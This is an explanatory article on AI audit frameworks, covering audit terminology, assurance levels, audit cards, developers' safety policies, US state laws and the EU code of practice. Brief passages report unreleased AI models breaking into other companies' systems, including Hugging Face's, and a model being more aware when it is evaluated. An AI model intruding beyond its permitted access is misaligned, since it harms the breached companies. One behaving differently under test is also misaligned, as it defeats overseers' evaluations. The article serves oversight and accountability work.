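# Published AI audit frameworks and cross-auditing between organisations

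## What an AI audit framework is and why its credibility is in question

An AI audit framework is a document that states how someone will check an AI system or the company behind it. It lists the criteria, the evidence the auditor may examine, the steps of the audit, who carries it out, and which findings will be made public. Banks, drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have been audited for decades, but audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are recent. Most people who depend on those models cannot inspect companies such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so they have to decide how much to believe what the companies publish about safety. An audit framework should help with that decision, but whether it does depends on details that are often not clear from the word "audit".

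### The basic terms

Standards bodies developed much of the vocabulary of auditing for manufactured goods, long before anyone wanted to audit an AI company. The closest term to "audit framework" in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, is "conformity assessment scheme". It means a set of rules and procedures that describes what is being assessed, identifies the requirements it has to meet and gives the method for assessing it. That definition doesn't cover who performs the assessment or what they publish, and a usable audit framework for AI companies has to cover both.

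The same vocabulary defines an audit as a process of obtaining information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the thing fulfils specified requirements. Someone must set those requirements beforehand, so a person who visits a company without agreed criteria has not audited it, even if they learn a lot.

People in AI policy use "audit" more loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, drew on a review of hundreds of assessment efforts, in which "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "red teaming" (probing a system to find its faults) sometimes meant the same activity and sometimes very different ones. Because the term is so loose, a legislature can require an audit and companies can comply without making anyone safer. One of Bogen's examples is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring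 tools against a specific measure of bias. These audits allow comparisons between organisations but are poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it will help a user break into a computer network. Evaluations supply evidence for an audit but are not audits themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against "abstraction error", which is drawing a conclusion about a whole organisation from one component examined in isolation. A model could pass every test even though the company guards it badly against theft, or staff use a version without the public version's safeguards.

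Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. ISO/IEC distinguish it from validation, which means checking whether a claim about future use is plausible. This distinction matters for AI because many safety promises concern the future. If a company promises to halt training once a model becomes dangerous, an auditor cannot verify the halt in advance, and can only check whether the company has the tests, staff and decision rules that would make a halt likely.

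Certification is a third party's statement that something meets the requirements. ISO/IEC call a company's statement about itself a declaration, so "self-certification" is a contradiction under their definitions. The phrase is still used to mean a firm's own declaration that it met a standard, with no outside check before others rely on it. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that an auditor is competent and impartial.

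All of these activities aim at assurance, or justified confidence that a claim is true. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI. Near the bottom, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the top, the auditor has seen enough to rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the best existing practice reached only the lowest level and that the upper two were not yet feasible. A reader therefore learns little from the bare statement that an outside body has audited a company.

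A safety framework is a developer's published statement of the risks it tracks and what it will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier developers, describes such policies as commitments by AI labs to evaluate and mitigate severe risks. An audit framework governs how somebody checks those commitments, and a company can publish a safety framework without one. For example, a developer might promise in its safety framework, "We will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and will not release one that exceeds our threshold." The matching audit framework would specify which test records the auditor receives, whether the auditor may rerun the tests, who chooses the auditor, and what happens to an unfavourable finding.

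Auditing a company only against its own promises also rewards companies for promising less. Brundage and colleagues point out that if a developer claims only that it "thought about safety" before release, confirming the claim is easy and nearly worthless. They want auditors to apply outside standards as well, including laws and good industry practice.

### Who can carry out an audit

ISO/IEC classify assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessment is one that a company performs on itself, even if it uses an outside consultant who acts for the company and under its control. Internal auditing and self-certification are both first-party assessments, but self-certification requires only a signature, without the inspection that an internal audit involves.

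A customer that inspects a supplier performs a second-party assessment. In this scheme, a regulator acting for consumers does too, because it represents users' interests. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

Rival companies fit the scheme badly. A competitor is independent of the firm it examines and need not use that firm's products, so it could count as a third party under the standard's wording. But a competitor gains if its rival looks unsafe, and it may also go easy on a rival that will soon be examining it. It is clearer to reserve "third-party audit" for audits by a body that is not the firm, its customer or its competitor, and to call an audit by a competitor a cross-audit. The standard has a related term, "peer assessment", for members of a group assessing one another, and older industries usually use the term "peer review". In the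 summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. By the definitions above, this was a mutual evaluation and fell well short of a cross-audit.

Governments can also audit directly or support other auditors. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) lists four possible arrangements: an independent body with government-backed powers to police and punish, audits wholly within government, audits by private expert organisations, and internal audits whose results the company discloses, at least in part. The 2026 paper favours private auditors, on the grounds that they can pay more, grow faster and bring more technical skill than a public agency, and that spreading the authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. These points are reasonable, but several of its authors work for organisations that carry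 out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research.

None of these auditors has both full access and full independence. According to Bogen, a company's own staff can see nearly everything and have the most to lose by reporting it, while an outsider with no contract can speak freely but may lack the technical details needed to check anything. Much of the argument over AI auditing concerns how to give outsiders access without making them less independent.

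### Why a favourable statement can tell outsiders nothing

According to Brundage and colleagues in 2026, most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. Such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Publishing more would not solve this problem, because some of the secrecy is legitimate. Companies have trade secrets, and a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a chemical weapon would itself be dangerous. The people who judge whether a model is ready also work for a company that wants to release it.

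So outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company says. How much they can trust it depends on whether a company with something to hide would have said the same thing. The following example, including all its numbers, is invented.

Suppose 1,000 firms have promised to follow a safety standard and 70% of them do. Every firm signs and publishes its own certificate of compliance, whether or not it complies. A customer who picks a firm at random and reads its certificate should still put the chance of compliance at 70%, because the firms that don't comply have certificates too.

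An auditor then examines these firms. The auditor passes 95% of the compliant firms and wrongly fails the rest, but also wrongly passes 40% of the firms that break the standard.

| | Auditor passes | Auditor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Firm does not comply | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

Of the 785 firms that pass, 665 comply, which is about 85%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

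P(complies | pass) = P(pass | complies) × P(complies) ÷ P(pass)

= (0.95 × 0.70) ÷ (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30)

= 0.665 ÷ 0.785 ≈ 0.85

For the self-signed certificate both pass rates are 100%, and the formula returns 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30), the 70% the customer started with.

Missed violations weaken a pass more than wrongly failed firms do. If the auditor never failed a compliant firm, a pass would still mean only about an 85% chance that the firm complies. If the auditor instead missed 10% of violations rather than 40%, that chance would be about 96%. The miss rate is also harder to measure, because violations the auditor overlooks usually stay hidden. A second auditor would help to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. The chance also depends on the starting estimate of compliance. In an industry where only 30% of firms comply, a firm that passed the original audit would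 have roughly a one in two chance of being compliant.

Self-certification can in principle be informative, if lying carries a serious enough penalty. Suppose the penalty deterred half of the 300 non-compliant firms from certifying themselves. Then 850 firms would hold certificates and 700 of them would be compliant, so a certified firm would have an 82% chance of being compliant, nearly as high as a firm passed by the mediocre auditor. Without a penalty, any firm can sign, so a certificate doesn't help distinguish compliant firms from non-compliant ones.

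Brundage and colleagues describe an adverse selection problem, in which careful developers pay for real safety work while careless ones spend less and make similar claims. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, careful developers get no return on their extra spending.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, which had also seen non-public material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response to the exchange. METR's criticism was of the argument, so the claim itself may still be true. But an outside reviewer's favourable verdicts are more informative if it sometimes publishes unfavourable ones, and a company's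 own report can hardly gain credibility in this way. A single case does not show how often METR or other reviewers miss problems.

### From proposals in 2020 to outside audits in 2026

Two papers from early 2020 set out most of the ideas now in use. In January, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that companies audit their own systems before release. They objected that external auditors usually arrived after the product had harmed people, and often could only query a model and read the answers, without seeing the training data or earlier versions.

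Their procedure has five stages, called SMACTR after the initials. In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might hurt. In mapping, they record who built which part and start a list of ways the system could fail. They then collect artifacts, meaning the documents the engineers should have written during development, and in testing they try to make the system fail. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's declared principles and either plan repairs or decide to drop the project. The paper illustrates the stages with an invented consultancy and two invented products, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens families for child abuse. It does not measure how many faults the method would catch. It acknowledges the main weakness, which is that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine and can end up managing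 its reputation.

In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues approached the problem from an outsider's perspective. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but hardly anyone could tell whether they kept them. The paper proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false and that people can assess using evidence and argument. An auditor can test one of its examples, "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", but has very little to test in a promise to act in line with society's interests. The goal was calibrated trust, meaning confidence in proportion to the evidence, which is what the invented example above calculates.

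"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" borrows its audit structure from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers set out a top-level claim, the argument for it and the evidence for that argument, so that a critic can challenge each separately. To address confidentiality, it suggests giving third-party auditors privileged and secure access to private information. It also raises the question of how a developer could verify that its competitors were not cutting corners, which leads towards cross-auditing. It recommends only a task force to study how to conduct third-party audits and who should pay for them.

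Practice has since moved some way towards the proposal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, to assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some safety researchers called the access too narrow. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for evaluations of this kind, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In December, six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to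 'monitor model safety'*).

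## What a published framework must contain to be checkable

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers with published safety frameworks, though the list predates the 2026 revisions. Anyone can read these documents, but a company can word a promise so loosely that almost no conduct would break it, or leave out the detail that would reveal a breach. For outsiders to check a company, its safety framework and the matching audit framework must together specify nine things.

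### The nine parts

A framework must first state its scope, meaning which models, uses and stages of development it covers. If a company promises only to assess "our models", an outsider who learns that a small update or a staff-only version went untested cannot tell whether the company broke its promise.

The framework has to state its criteria, or nobody can judge whether what the auditor finds is good enough. It should also list the evidence the company must keep and hand over, such as test logs, incident reports and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. Otherwise an outsider who reads that the auditor "found no problems" doesn't know whether the auditor searched the records or only watched a presentation.

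A framework must describe the test procedure because a model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A model with good tools and fifty attempts may solve a task that it fails on the first try, so an outsider who doesn't know the procedure can't tell whether a low score means the model is harmless or the test was weak. The framework must also set decision thresholds, the results that oblige the company to act, before testing begins. Otherwise, outsiders can't rule out that the company looked at the score first and then decided it was acceptable.

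The framework should name the office that makes each decision and anyone who can overrule it. Otherwise, outsiders cannot find out whether the person who approved a release was also responsible for meeting the release date. It should also state which results the company will publish and when. Without a publication rule, a missing report could mean that the audit never took place, is running late, or went badly.

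Repair rules set a deadline for fixing each fault and assign someone to confirm the fix. Without them, the public may learn that an auditor found a security flaw but not whether the company fixed it. Finally, the company should keep every old version of the framework, with dates and marked changes. Otherwise it can quietly weaken a promise just before breaking it, and anyone who compares its conduct with the current version will find nothing wrong.

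### Audit cards

Readers also need background to interpret the report each audit produces. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of that background, which an auditor can publish separately or inside an existing report. The list has six kinds of context and three principles that apply throughout (justifications, assumptions and limitations).

To see how much of this information auditors already disclose, researchers scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies. For each item, a report got 0 for leaving it out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

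| Item | What the report should state | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications | Why the auditor chose these methods and measures | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the test to bear on real harm | 0.56 |
| Limitations | Which conclusions the results cannot support | 1.30 |
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system, the purpose, the type of evaluation and when the result expires | 1.25 |
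| How | The set-up and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What the auditors could see, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the auditors were selected and paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent checks of the work and a way to submit corrections | 1.10 |

The overall average was 0.86. Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access and resources, and only three gave any about how the people involved were chosen and paid. Those three mostly covered the human comparison group that took the tests, not the core auditing team. None of the 20 stated obsolescence criteria, the conditions under which its findings would stop applying. Average scores also varied within a single company, ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across four Google DeepMind documents.

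The two lowest-scoring items are among those a reader most needs. An auditor who saw little, or who depends on the company for income, is more likely to miss a violation. The invented example in the previous section showed how much missed violations weaken a pass as evidence of compliance.

The scores measure only how fully a report describes the work. A report would get full marks for review if it stated that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. The three-point scale is also coarse. Reports since early 2025 may be better, though longer reports are not necessarily so. Google published a 217-page safety report with its Gemini 4 Argon model in 2026, and the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complained of often having no way to tell what its scores meant.

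Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosure about the integrity of the audit process. Only two did so for access and resources: the EU's AI Act with its draft code of practice, and an international scientific report on AI safety. None of the six company policies did, although several of those companies have since issued new versions.

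Filling in an audit card takes time that small auditors may not have, and readers cannot tell from the card alone whether it is accurate. The ten experts the team interviewed also said that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level, so the main users for now are other evaluators.

### AI Assurance Levels

Few readers will work through nine items for every audit. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which give readers a single grade instead.

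Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, a time-limited audit that relies heavily on the company's own information, as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. They want the developers closest to the state of the art to reach this level soon. They do not yet recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 to anyone. At these levels the auditor assumes even less, and by AAL-4 the checking is continuous.

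Auditors should get more access at higher audit levels. Depending on the audit, this can include access to a model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Higher levels also cost more, which is one reason not to require the highest level everywhere.

Stating an audit's level helps readers because the same finding can be much stronger evidence at one level than at another. If an auditor at AAL-1 writes, "We found no sign that the company hid failed tests," readers should remember that the auditor had little chance of finding one. Someone also has to confirm that the audit met its stated level.

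Grades also go out of date because companies change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

### How three developers' frameworks compare

The three developers' frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Some of OpenAI's newer practice appears only in its blog post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). All three frameworks are safety frameworks, and Anthropic's comes closest to also containing an audit framework.

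| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025, with a rewrite under way |
| When the company assesses risk | Every 3–6 months for all public models and some internal ones | Before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and after changes it judges important | Before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public use |
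| Capability thresholds | Four, from help with known types of chemical or biological weapon to automated research | "Critical" levels, plus lower "tracked" levels in some areas | "High" and "Critical" |
| Who accepts the risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases the board and a trust | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The company, with possible review by a Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee |
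| Record of changes | Change log, with marked-up copies of most revisions | Dated list of versions | Dated versions and a public summary of what changed in version 2 |

Anthropic's policy contains some clauses that an auditor can test and others that an auditor can't. Anthropic writes, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", which an auditor can test by checking the publication dates of these public assessments of the dangers from its models. Anthropic also promises, "We will put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, but no auditor can test this because Anthropic doesn't define how much effort is significant.

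A breach has already come to light because a policy set a specific deadline. The first version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that it had finished the latest round three days late. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed tests. That may well be a good reason, and readers can judge it because Anthropic published both the old rule and the new one.

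Auditors can't always check a threshold using numbers alone. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways, one of which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If a typical year's gains used to equal a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at the doubled pace would equal an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). But it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the speed-up, and two careful auditors could disagree about that. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and acknowledges that it has proved hard to make precise.

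Since February 2026 Anthropic has also promised less. Earlier versions of its framework committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Now it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. The change leaves auditors with fewer substantive promises to check. About once a year Anthropic will commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review won't judge whether the outcomes were safe.

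Anthropic must also obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its officers, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, decide whether the redactions are heavy. The trust can also request a review at any time. The reviewer receives an almost complete text, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The review is hard to place above AAL-1 because the reviewer mostly reads Anthropic's own account.

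Google DeepMind's framework leaves the company more discretion. For each critical capability, it recommends a level of protection against model theft on a scale from the research organisation RAND. An auditor could check a company against that scale. But Google DeepMind may go ahead if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", so missing the recommended level is not a breach.

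The framework also sets alert thresholds, which warn that a model may be approaching a dangerous capability. The company may move a threshold that a model has reached if it judges the danger still distant. This will sometimes be sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a change is justified unless the threshold values are published. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the new lower capability levels but found the governance section thin and external accountability limited. The framework's governance section is one paragraph long and names no office or committee.

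OpenAI's framework has fallen behind its practice. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced the next month that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

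*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities and had written almost nothing about evaluations. OpenAI has since begun using safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and said that a framework to codify the practice was still in preparation. No replacement for the 2025 document seems to have appeared by early December, so anyone auditing Astra would have to work out the rules from that document and several blog posts.

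It is also unclear who does the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI responded that the team still exists. A public list of who holds each duty, with dates, would help outsiders settle a dispute like this.

### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose a company promises, "We test models thoroughly before release." Two auditors could both read this reasonably and reach opposite verdicts. One passes the company after seeing 300 pages of test results. The other fails it because nobody tested whether the model can break into computer networks.

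The company starts with scope. "Release" could mean a public launch or a trial with ten customers, so the company writes "before anyone outside the company can use a model". It adds that a version with any further training counts as a new model. Next it replaces "thoroughly" with a specific danger, the ability to break into networks, and a test of 120 tasks with five attempts at each. The testers switch off the safeguards because criminals may find a way round them.

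The company then promises not to release a model that completes 20% or more of the tasks. The auditors can still disagree unless the company specifies how to calculate that percentage. Suppose the model succeeds at least once on 30 of the 120 tasks (25%), but in only 90 of its 600 attempts (15%). The auditor who counts tasks would fail the model, and the one who counts attempts would pass it.

Chance causes another problem. A model near the threshold might complete 23 tasks one day and 25 the next, and a company that can repeat the test will eventually get the result it wants. So the first full run has to count, and the auditor needs the records of every run, including abandoned ones. After adding rules on who decides, what the company publishes and how it repairs a breach, the company has this:

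> Before anyone outside the company can use a model, or any further-trained version of it, our test team will run it on Task Set 4, a fixed set of 120 network-intrusion tasks. The model will get five attempts at each task, with safeguards off and the tools listed in Annex A. A task counts as completed if any attempt succeeds. If the model completes 24 or more tasks in the first full run, we will not release it, and nobody in the company may waive this rule. We will give the auditor the logs of all runs at least seven days before release and publish the number of completed tasks on the day of release. If we break this rule, we will withdraw the model within 48 hours, and the auditor will publicly confirm the withdrawal.

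Two auditors with the same logs should now reach the same verdict. But they could both be approving a poor test, because the wording doesn't show that 24 is the right number or that the 120 tasks resemble real attacks. This is why an audit card is meant to include justifications and assumptions as well as results.

New research can also make precise rules outdated. For this reason, Anthropic dropped several specific testing rules in 2024, including one that set a fixed share of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities. The invented company can deal with this by replacing Task Set 4 whenever it likes, as long as it announces the change before testing the next model.

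### Secrets and teaching to the test

Companies object that this much detail would give away trade secrets and help attackers. They could also train a model to do well on a published test without making the model safer. Both concerns are reasonable, and the usual answer is tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts. Brundage and colleagues suggest a summary or redacted report for the public and the full version for the board, executives and in some cases regulators. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

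Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report, gives regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions, and gives at least 200 employees the full text. Until July 2026 its policy promised the full text to all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic attributed the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. It also discloses where it has cut text from the public version. When an external reviewer takes part, Anthropic asks the reviewer to state publicly whether the cuts are reasonable and whether any of them bear on a disagreement with the report, so readers can learn whether the missing text matters.

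Tiers also make tests harder to game. A company can publish the type of task, the number of attempts and the threshold while an outside body keeps the tasks themselves. That body can also publish a cryptographic hash of the task file, a short code computed from its contents. Once it retires and releases the tasks, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody altered them after the test. Secret tasks work less well if the model can tell it is being tested, and thezvi reported that Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of evaluations.

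Under tiered disclosure, the public still relies on whoever reads the full version. If the company chooses that reader and can also remove parts of their report, a redacted framework is hardly more checkable than a vague one. The public version therefore has to include the rules on who reads the full text and what they may publish about it.

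## How governments get firms to publish their frameworks

When a company publishes a precise framework, outsiders can catch it breaking a promise. Some companies publish one anyway, to reassure customers or head off stricter rules, but a company that expects to fall short does better with a vague framework or none. Governments can require companies to publish, make it easier for those that do to prove they obey the law, or protect them from lawsuits. They can also refuse to buy from companies that publish nothing, or negotiate a pledge. In the United States, the states have mostly required companies to publish, while the White House has preferred pledges.

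### A duty to publish and follow a framework

The California Legislature acted first with *SB 53*, which since 1 January 2026 has required large frontier developers to write a safety framework, put it into practice and publish it on their websites. They must also comply with it, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, so a developer that breaks a promise in its framework breaks state law. The duty applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, according to DLA Piper (2025). Some models therefore bring their developers extra duties in Europe but none under the California law.

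New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same two thresholds and a similar duty to publish a framework and follow it. The final version is milder than the one the legislature first passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

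In both states the public gets the framework and a report on each new model, while reports of safety incidents go to the state. False statements now carry a penalty, which in principle makes a company's own statements more informative. But a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million. If, for illustration, the state detected one violation in ten, the expected penalty for skipping a promised test would be $100,000. The company might lose more than that by delaying a release for a week.

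The chance of detection therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty. California protects employees who report violations, and New York is also hiring people to look for them. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help review the frameworks that companies submit.

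Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit, though both considered it. An August 2025 draft of California's SB 53 required annual independent audits, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, and Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists the same duty in an earlier text of the New York law. The Illinois General Assembly went further by including an audit duty in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes that duty as the first of its kind.

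| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit duties |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

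The Illinois auditor must receive all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any material breach, assess the company's internal controls, name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain what information they reviewed. Staufer and colleagues found that reports on frontier systems usually left out the last few of these, so the law should make it easier to judge how much an audit is worth.

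Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets and public safety, for example, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. But the state agency and the attorney general are also entitled to only the redacted version. An official who suspects that a company has redacted an embarrassing finding as a "trade secret" would need some other legal power to check.

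Companies still write the promises that auditors will judge them on. The Illinois law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the risks from a company's internal use of its own models. It doesn't set the thresholds or the level of security required. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, but the wording seems to let a company relax a promise, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

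The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Illinois passed its law despite the administration's strong opposition (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

### Codes that make compliance easier to prove

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models broad duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk, so companies may not know how much work is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific steps. Companies that choose to sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Others have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

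For the riskiest models, the code asks signatories for a safety framework and a report on each model. In most cases it also expects them to bring in independent outside evaluators. The Commission's AI Office receives the full documents, but signatories have to publish summaries only where this would help assess or reduce systemic risk. The public may therefore learn much less than the regulator. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

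The penalties behind the code are much larger than the American ones. The Act sets a maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but did not propose changing the starting dates for general-purpose models.

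A code can lead a regulator to check whether a company followed the steps instead of whether its models are safe. Codes also go out of date, so a company could complete every step for a danger the drafters foresaw in 2025 and miss one that appeared in 2026.

Illinois law has a similar shortcut. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, and a developer that opts in then complies with Illinois law by meeting the federal rules. If it fails to meet them, it also breaks Illinois law. The state can designate federal rules only if they include outside audits at least roughly as strict as its own, so a developer can't use the shortcut to avoid being audited.

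### Liability shields and purchasing conditions

A company may care more about lawsuits than about a $1 million penalty, because victims could claim billions of dollars if its model helped someone shut down a power grid. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February and separate from the law that Pritzker signed, would limit such claims. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, or through certain agreements with a federal agency.

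This would give companies a much stronger reason to publish a protocol than to write a good one. Suppose a developer forgets to test whether a model can break into networks, and a criminal then uses the model to attack a hospital. If a court found the developer careless but not reckless, the patients could lose their claim because the developer had published a protocol. It would be better to protect only companies that had followed their protocol and let an outside auditor confirm it. Even then, a company would have less to lose from any harm that the auditor missed.

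Governments can also make a published framework a condition of buying from a firm. A state agency that wants an AI system for its call centres could refuse to consider any supplier without a published framework and a recent audit. This wouldn't normally require a new law on AI developers, and states might still be able to do it even if Congress took away other options. One federal bill would override state laws on frontier safety but not state purchasing rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

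Purchasing conditions stop working when the company doesn't need the sale, or needs it less than the government needs the product. The government may also receive the safety documents in confidence, so the public never sees them. To get them published, the government has to require publication in the contract, which should also state whether the company's promises cover every version of the model or only the one the government bought.

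### Negotiated pledges

On 29 September 2026 President Trump released a one-page accord on AI safety. He and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and the social media platform X had signed it, CNA reported. It came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The accord has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
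- an internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended
- an external auditor or evaluator that independently assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and companies have no other obligation to follow it. It sets no penalty for dropping out and does not require the auditor's findings to be published. The auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as intended, which is a weak test because the company decides what it intends them to do. If a company designs a monitor to review one in every thousand conversations, and the monitor does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control was operating as intended.

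Companies benefit from such a pledge because it shows a worried public that they are acting. It also lets them help write the rules, since the accord has them meet regularly to establish standards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the pledge's steps into law.

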